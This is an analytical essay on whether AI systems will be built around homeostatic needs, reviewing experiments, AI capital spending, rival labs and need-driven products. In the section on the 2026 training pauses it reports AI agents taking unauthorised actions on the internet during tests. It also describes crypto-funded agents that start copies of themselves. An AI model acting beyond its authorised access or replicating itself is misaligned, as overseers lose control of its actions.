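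### Asking a model to keep a number in range

A designer who writes a need into a prompt relies on the model to respond to it sensibly, possibly for hundreds of steps. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do this when the instructions plainly explain the goal and the rewards.

In the simplest task involving homeostasis, the model has to keep one number near a target for 100 steps. At each step it sees the current level, the rewards for its last action and everything that has happened so far, and it replies with a whole number to add. The level also changes at random by between −5 and 3, so it falls by 1 on average. The model earns one point for every unit it adds, but if the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of distance. Adding 30 units when the level is on target would earn 30 points and lose about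 300.

In a harder version, the model must maintain two levels. In one of the other two tasks, it must harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, and in the other, it must build up two totals evenly as the returns to each diminish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the model a separate reward for each objective, so a large gain in one could not hide a loss in another.

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with ten runs per model. Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the model acted sensibly for tens of steps and then failed in a recognisable way. Sometimes it pushed a level far above its target, adding more and more as the penalties grew. Sometimes it maintained one objective and neglected the other, or repeated a pattern of numbers that the task didn't require. These failures began while the prompt was still far below the model's maximum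 length, so the models had not run out of room for the history.

In this experiment, describing a set point to the models was not enough to make them maintain it. This is a problem for designs that leave regulation entirely to the model. One line of ordinary code that adds whatever is missing would keep the level in or near the range throughout. A designer could therefore regulate the level with such code and use the language model only for decisions that need language.

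The failures don't show that the models needed a drive of their own. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their earlier answers, which filled more and more of the prompt as the run went on. If so, shortening the history or training the models on long tasks might help as much as adding a motivational architecture. The experiment also doesn't test homeostatic reinforcement learning, because the researchers only reported the rewards to the models as text and didn't train the models on them.

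Both models were small, inexpensive products from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose still used only these two in the revised version they published in February 2026, yet they draw conclusions about "current LLMs". Whether newer models still drift is an open question, and testing them would cost little because each run takes only 100 short replies.

### A human figure made of dots

People can usually recognise a human figure at once from a point-light display, in which a dozen or so dots mark the body's main joints. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, later published in *Neuron*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) showed a slightly rotated display to a model that can process images, and its answer was that the picture seemed to be a constellation. Antonio Damasio, a co-author, had earlier worked with Man on a proposal for self-preserving machines.

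The researchers report that Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to recognise simple displays even when they exaggerated the positions of the limbs. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but small rotations could still cause errors. Moving displays were also difficult. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) built a separate benchmark for moving displays in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, because the body's motion is the only source of meaning in them.

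Kadambi and her co-authors make a much broader proposal in the *Neuron* paper. They distinguish external embodiment (interacting with the world) from internal embodiment (keeping a lasting model of one's own internal state). UCLA Health gives fatigue, uncertainty and physiological need as examples of such states. The researchers want developers to give multimodal models internal variables and homeostatic regulation, and expect this to help the models generalise and behave more cooperatively.

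The dot test doesn't evaluate this proposal because it included no models with internal variables. The researchers link the test to the proposal by noting that people seem to use knowledge of their own bodies to interpret the movements of others. But this is knowledge of how limbs move, which a robot could acquire by practising movements, without having needs such as hunger. A model might acquire enough of it from video.

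Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on Gemini 2.0 although neither model has a body, which suggests that ordinary development can reduce the problem. Kadambi and colleagues accept that more training and better architectures are likely to overcome such limitations. They add that the models would still lack bodily experience, but if ordinary development overcomes the limitations, the case for internal variables has to rest on some other benefit.

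The benefit they discuss most is social. They cite experiments in which reinforcement learning agents helped one another only when researchers had coupled the agents' homeostatic states. These experiments are relevant, but they used small agents. A designer would have to choose to couple a large model's internal state to a user's well-being, and the model would have to measure that well-being correctly.

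Kadambi and colleagues also call for new benchmarks of internal embodiment, including simulated homeostatic tasks. A model built to regulate internal variables would probably do well on these, because they test what it was built to do. To show a wider benefit, researchers would have to test the same model with and without the variables on tasks that don't mention them, such as recognising the dots.

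### Motivation without a built-in need

People work harder on some tasks than on others, and psychologists explain this partly by people's needs. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in five models with no added needs: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Each model was asked to rate its motivation for a task from 0 to 100. The ratings varied widely. Explaining computer code tended to score high, while counting to a billion scored low. Two ratings of the same task were usually consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88.

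The ratings predicted some of what the models did. When a model had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate session. When it made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as scored by another language model. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, so ratings account for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in quality.

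Part of this correlation may reflect difficulty. A model that has learned which tasks language models do well could rate those tasks highly and then do well on them without being motivated. No model could count to a billion in a reply of normal length, for example.

The researchers partly avoided this problem by changing only the wording around the task. Offers of $1,000 and threats of punishment made the models more likely to choose a task. Telling them that the work was futile or meaningless made their answers shorter and worse. But wording meant to motivate them improved the quality of their work only for some combinations of model and message.

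These results are easier to explain by what the models learned than by needs. According to the message about futility, there was "no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions may have complied. Models are also trained on a lot of text in which discouraged people do poor work. Nothing inside them ran low and had to be restored, so the ratings are not evidence of a need. Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but don't claim that the models experience anything.

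These findings still bear on whether developers will add needs, because an ordinary model can already act like an assistant that seems keen to help. To be worth adding, a motivational architecture would have to do something that a sentence in the prompt cannot.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) compared incentive wording with a change in the agent's actual resources. Two models attempted 60 tasks with checkable results, in 240 runs total. Incentive wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though an experiment of this size could miss a small one. Allocating resources differently raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su counts model size and the amount of reasoning as resources, so this gain, like most of ValuePlanner's, probably came from more compute.

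Su proposes that an agent's future resources should depend on its verified results, but explicitly doesn't claim that agents have needs. Under this proposal, an incentive is real only if it changes what the agent can do or what it gains by doing it. For example, a budget the agent can't spend has no effect. A token budget meant to work as a need must meet the same condition.

### When better models replace the structure around them

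D2A and ValuePlanner both surround a language model with hand-designed structure. Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that such structure will lose its value as models improve. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that answer questions about databases.

They used three OpenAI models: o3 (early 2025), GPT-5 (mid-2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026). Each model worked in two settings. In one, it was part of an agent that specialists had designed for data analysis, with fixed stages for tasks such as writing and repairing database queries. In the other, it ran as a general coding agent that could explore the data and run programs without fixed stages.

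On TAG-Bench, a set of questions that combine calculation with general knowledge, the specialised agent was more accurate than the general one and used fewer tokens when both used o3. With the later models the general agent was more accurate, and by GPT-5.6 Sol its lead was large. The general agent also led with GPT-5.6 Sol on a second benchmark, which involves data scattered across a company's systems. Its accuracy there rose by more than 35 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the number of turns it took per question fell to about a quarter.

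The developers of one specialised agent had not published all of its code, so Patel and colleagues used its published prompt and rebuilt one stage from a written description. This could have lowered the agent's scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the same reconstruction led with o3 and fell behind with later models.

Some added structure was still useful. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining mistakes came from misunderstanding the question or the data, such as using the wrong table. Patel and colleagues had the agent study the databases in advance and write itself a short set of notes, which took less than three minutes and cost $1.09. These notes raised its accuracy on new questions by 19 points, but a much longer set on how the databases were organised slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that structure that compensates for a model's weaknesses will matter less over time,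 while information the model can't have learned in training will continue to matter.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defends hand-designed structure because developers rarely have enough data to search through all possible designs, and because a design based on a theory of the mind is easier for people to interpret. One of its examples is a planner with six modules inspired by the brain's prefrontal cortex, including one that breaks up the task and one that looks for errors. The planner did well on several planning tests. But the paper also describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 as a single module that reflects the same principles as a psychological method in which people think aloud. In that case, developers trained a useful structure into the model, so they no longer had to build it around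 the model.

Patel and colleagues' agents had no needs, so their experiment bears on needs-based design only by analogy. A need written into a prompt combines a measurement with a way of acting on it. Even a very capable model can't know how much battery charge or how many tokens it has left without a reading, so the measurement should stay useful. The rest of a motivational architecture determines how the system responds to a low reading. This might have helped the models that drifted in *BioBlue*, but a better model may be able to work out the right response unaided. Developers would then have little reason to add more than the measurement and a line in the prompt.

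## What AI developers spend on and build

Human and Watkins expected developers to keep adding data and compute. Companies' spending is one way to check this. In 2024 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest builders of data centres, made about $250 billion in capital investments. They plan to invest nearly three times as much in 2026.

### Capital spending since 2024

Capital spending pays for things that a company will use for years, such as buildings, chips and electrical equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion between July and September 2026, which was 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. The Financial Times put their total for 2025 at $410 billion.

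The companies also raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. The table shows the plans Fitzgerald collected alongside actual spending in the first nine months, as reported in a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent, January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
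| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $496.7 billion |

Fitzgerald's own figure for the nine months is higher, at over $515 billion, probably because some counts include leased equipment and others don't. All of these totals overstate spending on AI because they include fixed assets other than data centres, as well as chips that run ordinary websites. They also don't separate chips that train new models from chips that answer customers' questions.

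The four companies' capital spending rose from 64% of the cash their businesses generated in the first nine months of 2025 to more than 99% in the same months of 2026. Google and Meta stopped buying back shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, adds that the companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 13%.

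Any further increase therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders than earlier ones did. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. When Fitzgerald wrote at the end of October, the four had begun to describe their plans for 2027 but had given no figures. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that capital spending by the largest data centre companies could reach $1,163 billion that year, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow could cover. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, after investing $88.1 billion across the whole company in 2026.

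### The largest clusters and the longest contracts

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. As a rough estimate, if each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site could run about 470,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, together they could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly 7,000 times the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. SpaceX might not use the whole site for one model, and it also rents chips to other developers.

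One of its customers is Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion.

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the prospectus, so outsiders' totals differ. Forlini's total is $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds the individual deals up to $782–807 billion, but mixes guaranteed minimums with maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not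 cancel or would owe even if it didn't use the capacity.

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown quickly, though their total is less clear. By Tom's Hardware's count, its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later. Anthropic then added about $245 billion in new minimum payments, including leases. Its five largest deals together would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

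Adding these contracts to the capital spending of the large technology companies would count some equipment twice, because Anthropic rents equipment that other companies buy. The same chip can appear both in Google's capital spending and in Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

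OpenAI's accounts are not public in the same way, but journalists have obtained its audited results for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's costs as $34 billion and its revenue as $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Contracts on this scale are good evidence of commitment because, unlike a chief executive who merely praises scaling, a company that signs a ten-year contract loses a great deal if it is wrong. The contracts don't show that the companies are right. For Anthropic, that depends partly on its customers, who can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue of about two dollars for each dollar of compute shows that people will pay for today's models, but not how much more they would pay for models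 trained with ten times the compute.

Long contracts also make later spending harder to interpret. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, so part of its 2026 compute bill reflects what its managers believed in 2025. If they lost faith in scaling in 2028, they would still owe most of the money. A decision to keep the SpaceX agreement, which is worth up to $120.5 billion, would show more about what Anthropic believes at the time, because from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

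### Capability beside spending

Models have improved while spending has grown. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. The scores below come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Release | Score | The four companies' capital spending that year |
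|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About $250 billion |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About $410 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | $720–740 billion (planned) |

Differences between scores are more useful than ratios. The scale has no true zero, so GPT-6 Astra is not "a third more capable" than GPT-4. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. It later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

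Progress on the index has therefore been roughly steady since 2024, while annual spending has almost tripled. We would expect this pattern if each equal gain in score required multiplying compute by the same factor, much as scaling laws predict for loss. But several other things changed at the same time, and capital spending is a poor measure of the compute used for a particular model. Much of the money companies spent in 2026 went into buildings and chips that were not ready when OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra.

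Algorithms improved too. Epoch estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together have the same effect as multiplying compute by twelve each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 44% of that growth. The two causes are hard to separate completely because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments.

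GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. At that point, OpenAI seems to have gained more from further training of a smaller model, including RL, than from a larger pretraining run.

AI systems now also contribute to the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Running these AI systems also takes compute, so more compute may have improved models partly by speeding up the search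 for better methods, not only through larger training runs.

Developers have plainly kept adding compute, as forecast. But all this makes a rising index weaker evidence for the value of scale alone. Companies change everything at once when they release a new model, so researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data mix to measure that value, as in the experiments behind the scaling laws.

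### Where the compute goes

Pretraining used to take most of the compute for training a language model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave reinforcement learning and long reasoning a much larger role, and other developers followed. xAI reported in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on a scale comparable to pretraining. As a result, developers now have to collect tasks with checkable answers as well as text.

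Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so Anthropic's prospectus is unusually useful. Tom's Hardware used it to compare the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
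| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving customers took 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later, although the amount more than doubled. The share fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold and reasoning models use many more tokens for each answer. This was partly because compute was scarce. Anthropic wrote that its customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. Greater efficiency probably also helped. For example, the company claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through better efficiency and a lower price.

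The table doesn't separate pretraining from RL, and its last category includes a lot of inference, from models generating attempts during RL and from staff using Claude. So a developer can shift most of its compute from learning to generating text and still record the cost as research.

This shift towards RL still counts as scaling, but RL is also the stage at which engineers could most easily add a drive. As RL takes up more of training, more of a model's behaviour depends on the reward engineers choose. So far, developers have used the extra compute mainly to reward models for completing tasks.

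### Power, chips and late deliveries

Microsoft was the only one of the four companies to lower its 2026 spending plan between July and October. Fitzgerald attributes the $5 billion cut to other companies delivering capacity late. A fall in spending can therefore mean that a developer could not get what it had ordered.

Power is one of the main causes of delay. A new data centre may need a grid connection, stronger transmission lines and more generation, and each can take longer than installing the chips. Anthropic has warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. American regulators are also reconsidering who should pay. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for connecting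 data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK reports. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, which makes expansion more expensive but may reduce local opposition.

Some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The agreements will outlast several generations of hardware and perhaps the current way of building models. A company can use the electricity for any kind of AI that requires a lot of computation, including a system built around needs.

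Chips are the other limit. Anthropic warned investors about shortages of chips and data centre equipment. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. A shortage of this memory can delay a data centre even when processor factories have spare capacity.

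Anthropic has responded to the compute shortage by spreading its work across Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. It is also arranging data centres of its own, which partners will build and run, because its main suppliers compete with it and could keep scarce capacity for themselves. Companies would have little reason to pay for such expensive measures if they expected to need less compute.

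### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI temporarily halted some reinforcement learning in 2026 after AI agents in tests took unauthorised actions on the internet, and Anthropic had done the same by the beginning of September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, after 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI had by then repaired weaknesses in its research systems and barred its most advanced models from the internet during training. That restriction may matter for longer than the pause,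 because an agent that can't use the internet has fewer kinds of experience to learn from.

Anthropic's second interruption delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a change its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI has resumed its training, but Anthropic has not yet begun its next pretraining run.

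Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is short compared with Anthropic's contracts, some of which run for ten years or more. At the second quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $2.6 billion on compute in that time. The chips need not sit idle during the delay, because the company treats its compute as one shared resource and can use the same chips to serve customers or run safety research.

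These pauses are weak evidence about the returns to scaling, because neither company stopped on the grounds that larger runs no longer worked. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wants governments to block the training of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could limit scaling even if companies wanted to keep scaling and could afford to. It might also make developers more interested in goals with upper limits, if they could show that such goals made a model safer.

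### Money for rival methods

Some well-known researchers have left large companies because they think language models are the wrong foundation, and investors have given their startups unusually large sums. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

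AMI builds world models, which predict how a situation will develop. In its method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, one network converts a scene into a compressed description and a second predicts the description of a later scene. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the description of what happened. The compression lets the system ignore details that don't matter. In an example from IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026), a self-driving car has to predict the path of a bouncing ball but not its exact texture. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best one.

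The machine needs some measure of good and bad to choose the best result. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* included a fixed "intrinsic cost" component for this purpose. It measures the agent's discomfort, which LeCun compared to pain and hunger, so it is close to a drive. However, AMI has raised its money on the promise of world models, and the applications it has in mind, such as industrial control and healthcare, don't depend on a machine having needs. LeCun's 2022 design shows that needs and world models could be combined, but it doesn't show that AMI is building machines with needs.

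AMI also needs large amounts of compute. ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) names compute and talent as AMI's two main costs. The company began with about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said it is starting with fundamental research and should not be expected to earn revenue quickly. A lack of products in its first year would therefore be weak evidence against the method.

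David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, instead wants agents to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Huang and Lin, who invested in his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Silver has said that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel", according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion including the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it on the deal.

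This approach does not need human text, but it still depends on compute. An agent that starts with no human knowledge has to discover even simple things, which may take an enormous number of attempts. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud. Ineffable's approach is close to what Sutton recommends, and Silver and Sutton have written together about agents that learn mainly from experience.

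Ineffable's hardest design problem may be choosing the reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes its methods as those behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. In Go, the reward is obvious because every game ends in a win or a loss. A simulated world has no such result, so Silver's team has to decide what the agent should try to achieve. It could give the agent an energy level to maintain and reward it for moving closer to the target level. But Silver and his investors describe a general learner, not a machine with needs of its own.

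| Company | Money raised | Main source of learning | Needs large compute? | Needs at the centre of the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Predicting how scenes change | Yes | No, although LeCun's 2022 design included something similar |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Trial and error in simulations | Yes | No |

Other companies are working on world models. World Labs, founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion shortly before AMI did. Odyssey raised $310 million in June (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* also describes two companies founded by former OpenAI researchers. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is looking beyond current language models, and Jerry Tworek's Core Automation wants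 to build models that keep learning after release.

AMI, Ineffable, World Labs and Odyssey raised about $3.4 billion between them. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much on capital investment about every day and a half. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Investors strongly favour the established method, but the difference in research effort is smaller than these figures suggest, because the large companies' spending also pays for serving customers, and a new company can test an idea on a small scale before it needs a large data centre.

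The same investors also back both sides. Nvidia has invested in AMI and Ineffable, and Google has invested in Ineffable and supplies its chips while still developing its own language models. Nvidia can sell processors whichever method wins, as long as it needs a lot of computation. Such an investment is therefore only weak evidence that a company expects language models to fail.

If Silver's agents overtook language models, developers would need much less human text but would probably keep buying compute. Human and Watkins's forecast of more powerful computing resources would still hold. Whether their forecast of more data held would depend on whether we count an agent's own experience as data. Success for either company would do little to advance needs-based design, unless its engineers found that they needed something like hunger to determine what the system pursues.

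## Who builds machines with needs, and what holds others back

Toy and game companies have sold machines built around needs since the 1990s. In 2026 a few startups released software agents that have to earn money to pay for their own computing. Neither AMI nor Ineffable plans to build a machine around needs, and the leading AI laboratories, judging by what they publish, have left needs out of their models.

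### Toys, games and robot pets

The most widely used machines with needs are for entertainment.

| Product | Needs | What they control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamagotchi, an electronic pet (1996) | Hunger, happiness | When it calls its owner, how it grows and when it dies | Tens of millions of units |
| *Creatures*, a computer game (1996) | Hunger, pain, tiredness, boredom and others | What the animals do and what they learn | Hundreds of thousands of copies |
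| AIBO, Sony's robot dog (1999) | Affection, exploration, exercise, charge | Which activity it starts next | About 150,000 units by 2006 |
| *The Sims 4*, a computer game (2014) | Hunger, energy, hygiene, fun and others | What a character does when the player leaves it alone | Over 70 million players by 2023 |

These needs make a character seem alive, but they don't have to make it good at anything. A Tamagotchi can't feed itself, so when its hunger meter runs low, it beeps until its owner presses a button. A character in *The Sims* can walk to the fridge, though, and later versions of AIBO could find their way back to the charger.

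*Creatures* came closest to homeostatic reinforcement learning. Each animal in the game had a small neural network and a simulated body chemistry. When an action lowered one of the animal's drives, the game released a reward chemical that strengthened the connections behind that action. Its makers were selling a learning agent with needs 18 years before Keramati and Gutkin published their theory of it.

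Bandai, the maker of Tamagotchi, had considered something similar in a physical toy. *Synthetic Intelligence* describes a concept that a visiting researcher developed there in 1990 for a small robot. It would have a neural network, and its behaviour would depend on hunger, fatigue, curiosity and happiness. Robots that do useful work rarely have anything like this outside the laboratory. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) presents a research design that converts low energy or time pressure into a motivational signal that affects how a vehicle or robot moves.

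The sales figures show that many people enjoy looking after a machine. They are poor evidence that giving a programming assistant needs would improve it, because people don't buy Tamagotchis for their ability to do tasks.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Running a software agent takes computing power, which someone has to pay for. *On the Day They Experience* (2025) proposed that agents could hold their own cryptocurrency and use it to buy computing power, sustaining a digital "metabolism". In February 2026, Sigil Wen, a 21-year-old developer, released a working version called the Automaton.

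The Automaton is a free template that anyone can use to start an agent. As Bankless describes it, the agent regularly checks its wallet balance, cuts back when the balance is low, and stops when it reaches zero. It can earn money by building websites or selling services. It can use some of any profit to start a copy of itself with its own wallet, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*.

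The only figure for its use is weak. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports thousands of agents within days of the release. It adds that some spent $1,000 of server credit within minutes, which suggests that some agents managed their money poorly.

A larger experiment began on 27 July 2026, when PawLogic opened iLands to the public. People use it to create AI characters, each with a personality, a memory and an account of computing credits called "tokens". PawLogic's *iLands launches* contrasts these characters with ordinary agents, which finish a task and reset.

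Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, gave these figures in a statement that Smith (2026) posted in September. About 1,000 tokens pay for one dollar of computing. A new agent gets between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens and spends an average of about 230 a day, so without income it would last between 13 and 43 days. An agent that runs out goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in this state at the time, and PawLogic was covering much of the cost of running the others.

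iLands has grown quickly since then, to over 89,000 agents in early October by the company's own count, which Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* reports. It is still tiny beside the large developers. At Tang's average rate, 89,000 agents would use about $20,000 of computing a day, while Anthropic's compute cost about 3,000 times as much per day in the second quarter.

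Many of the agents look for work by email. On 9 September one called Pip wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, offering portraits and online research. Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports that Pip got a $20 job after Shevlin posted the email on X, and another $50 for describing what it is like to be an AI agent. Another agent, Wren, asked a local newspaper on Long Island for $75 for a 700-word article. By 29 September Wren had earned nothing and, according to its log, had enough resources for five more days.

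Most iLands agents seem to depend on their owners to keep them running, as a Tamagotchi does, rather than supporting themselves as a business would. Users still buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a report in *Nature*.

Running out of tokens has a real consequence for these agents, whereas an unmet conversational need, such as affiliation, has none. It's less clear that a shortage changes how they behave while running. Pip looked for work with about two and a half months of tokens left, and Wren was still looking with five days left. An agent simply instructed to earn money would look for work at any balance. PawLogic could test this by assigning balances at random and checking whether agents with less money spend less, choose different jobs or write more emails.

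Money in a wallet also has no upper limit. A homeostatic drive penalises having too much as well as too little, but an Automaton can always spend a surplus on making another Automaton. These designs therefore lack the cap that attracts some safety researchers to homeostatic goals.

iLands is probably the nearest thing yet to the outcome of addition, because its agents run on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. But nobody has published a test in which agents with a limited budget do better work than the same agents with free computing. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, also put a budget-based metabolism around a language model, as a proof of concept for studying artificial life in the open economy. Their aim was to produce lifelike behaviour, not a more useful assistant.

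### Research firms and leading laboratories

Three companies have closer links to the theory of needs. Conscium, which helped fund the foraging experiments by Solms's group, also works on checking how well other companies' AI agents perform. VERSES, where Kiefer works, sells decision-making software based on active inference, the method that Solms's agents used. An engineer could make a healthy energy level one of the software's preferred observations, but a business customer is more likely to choose something like punctual deliveries. SingularityNET, which Goertzel leads, is developing software for general intelligence that could use a motivational system such as OpenPsi. None of the three appears to have a widely used product with needs of its own.

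The leading laboratories don't appear to have described a model with a persistent need in any system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) or published training method. They reward models for completing tasks, giving answers people prefer and following written principles. *Against Coercion* (2026) summarises the mainstream view that these models are tools without goals, values or interests of their own. Developers keep much of their training secret, so they could have tried building models with needs without publishing the results.

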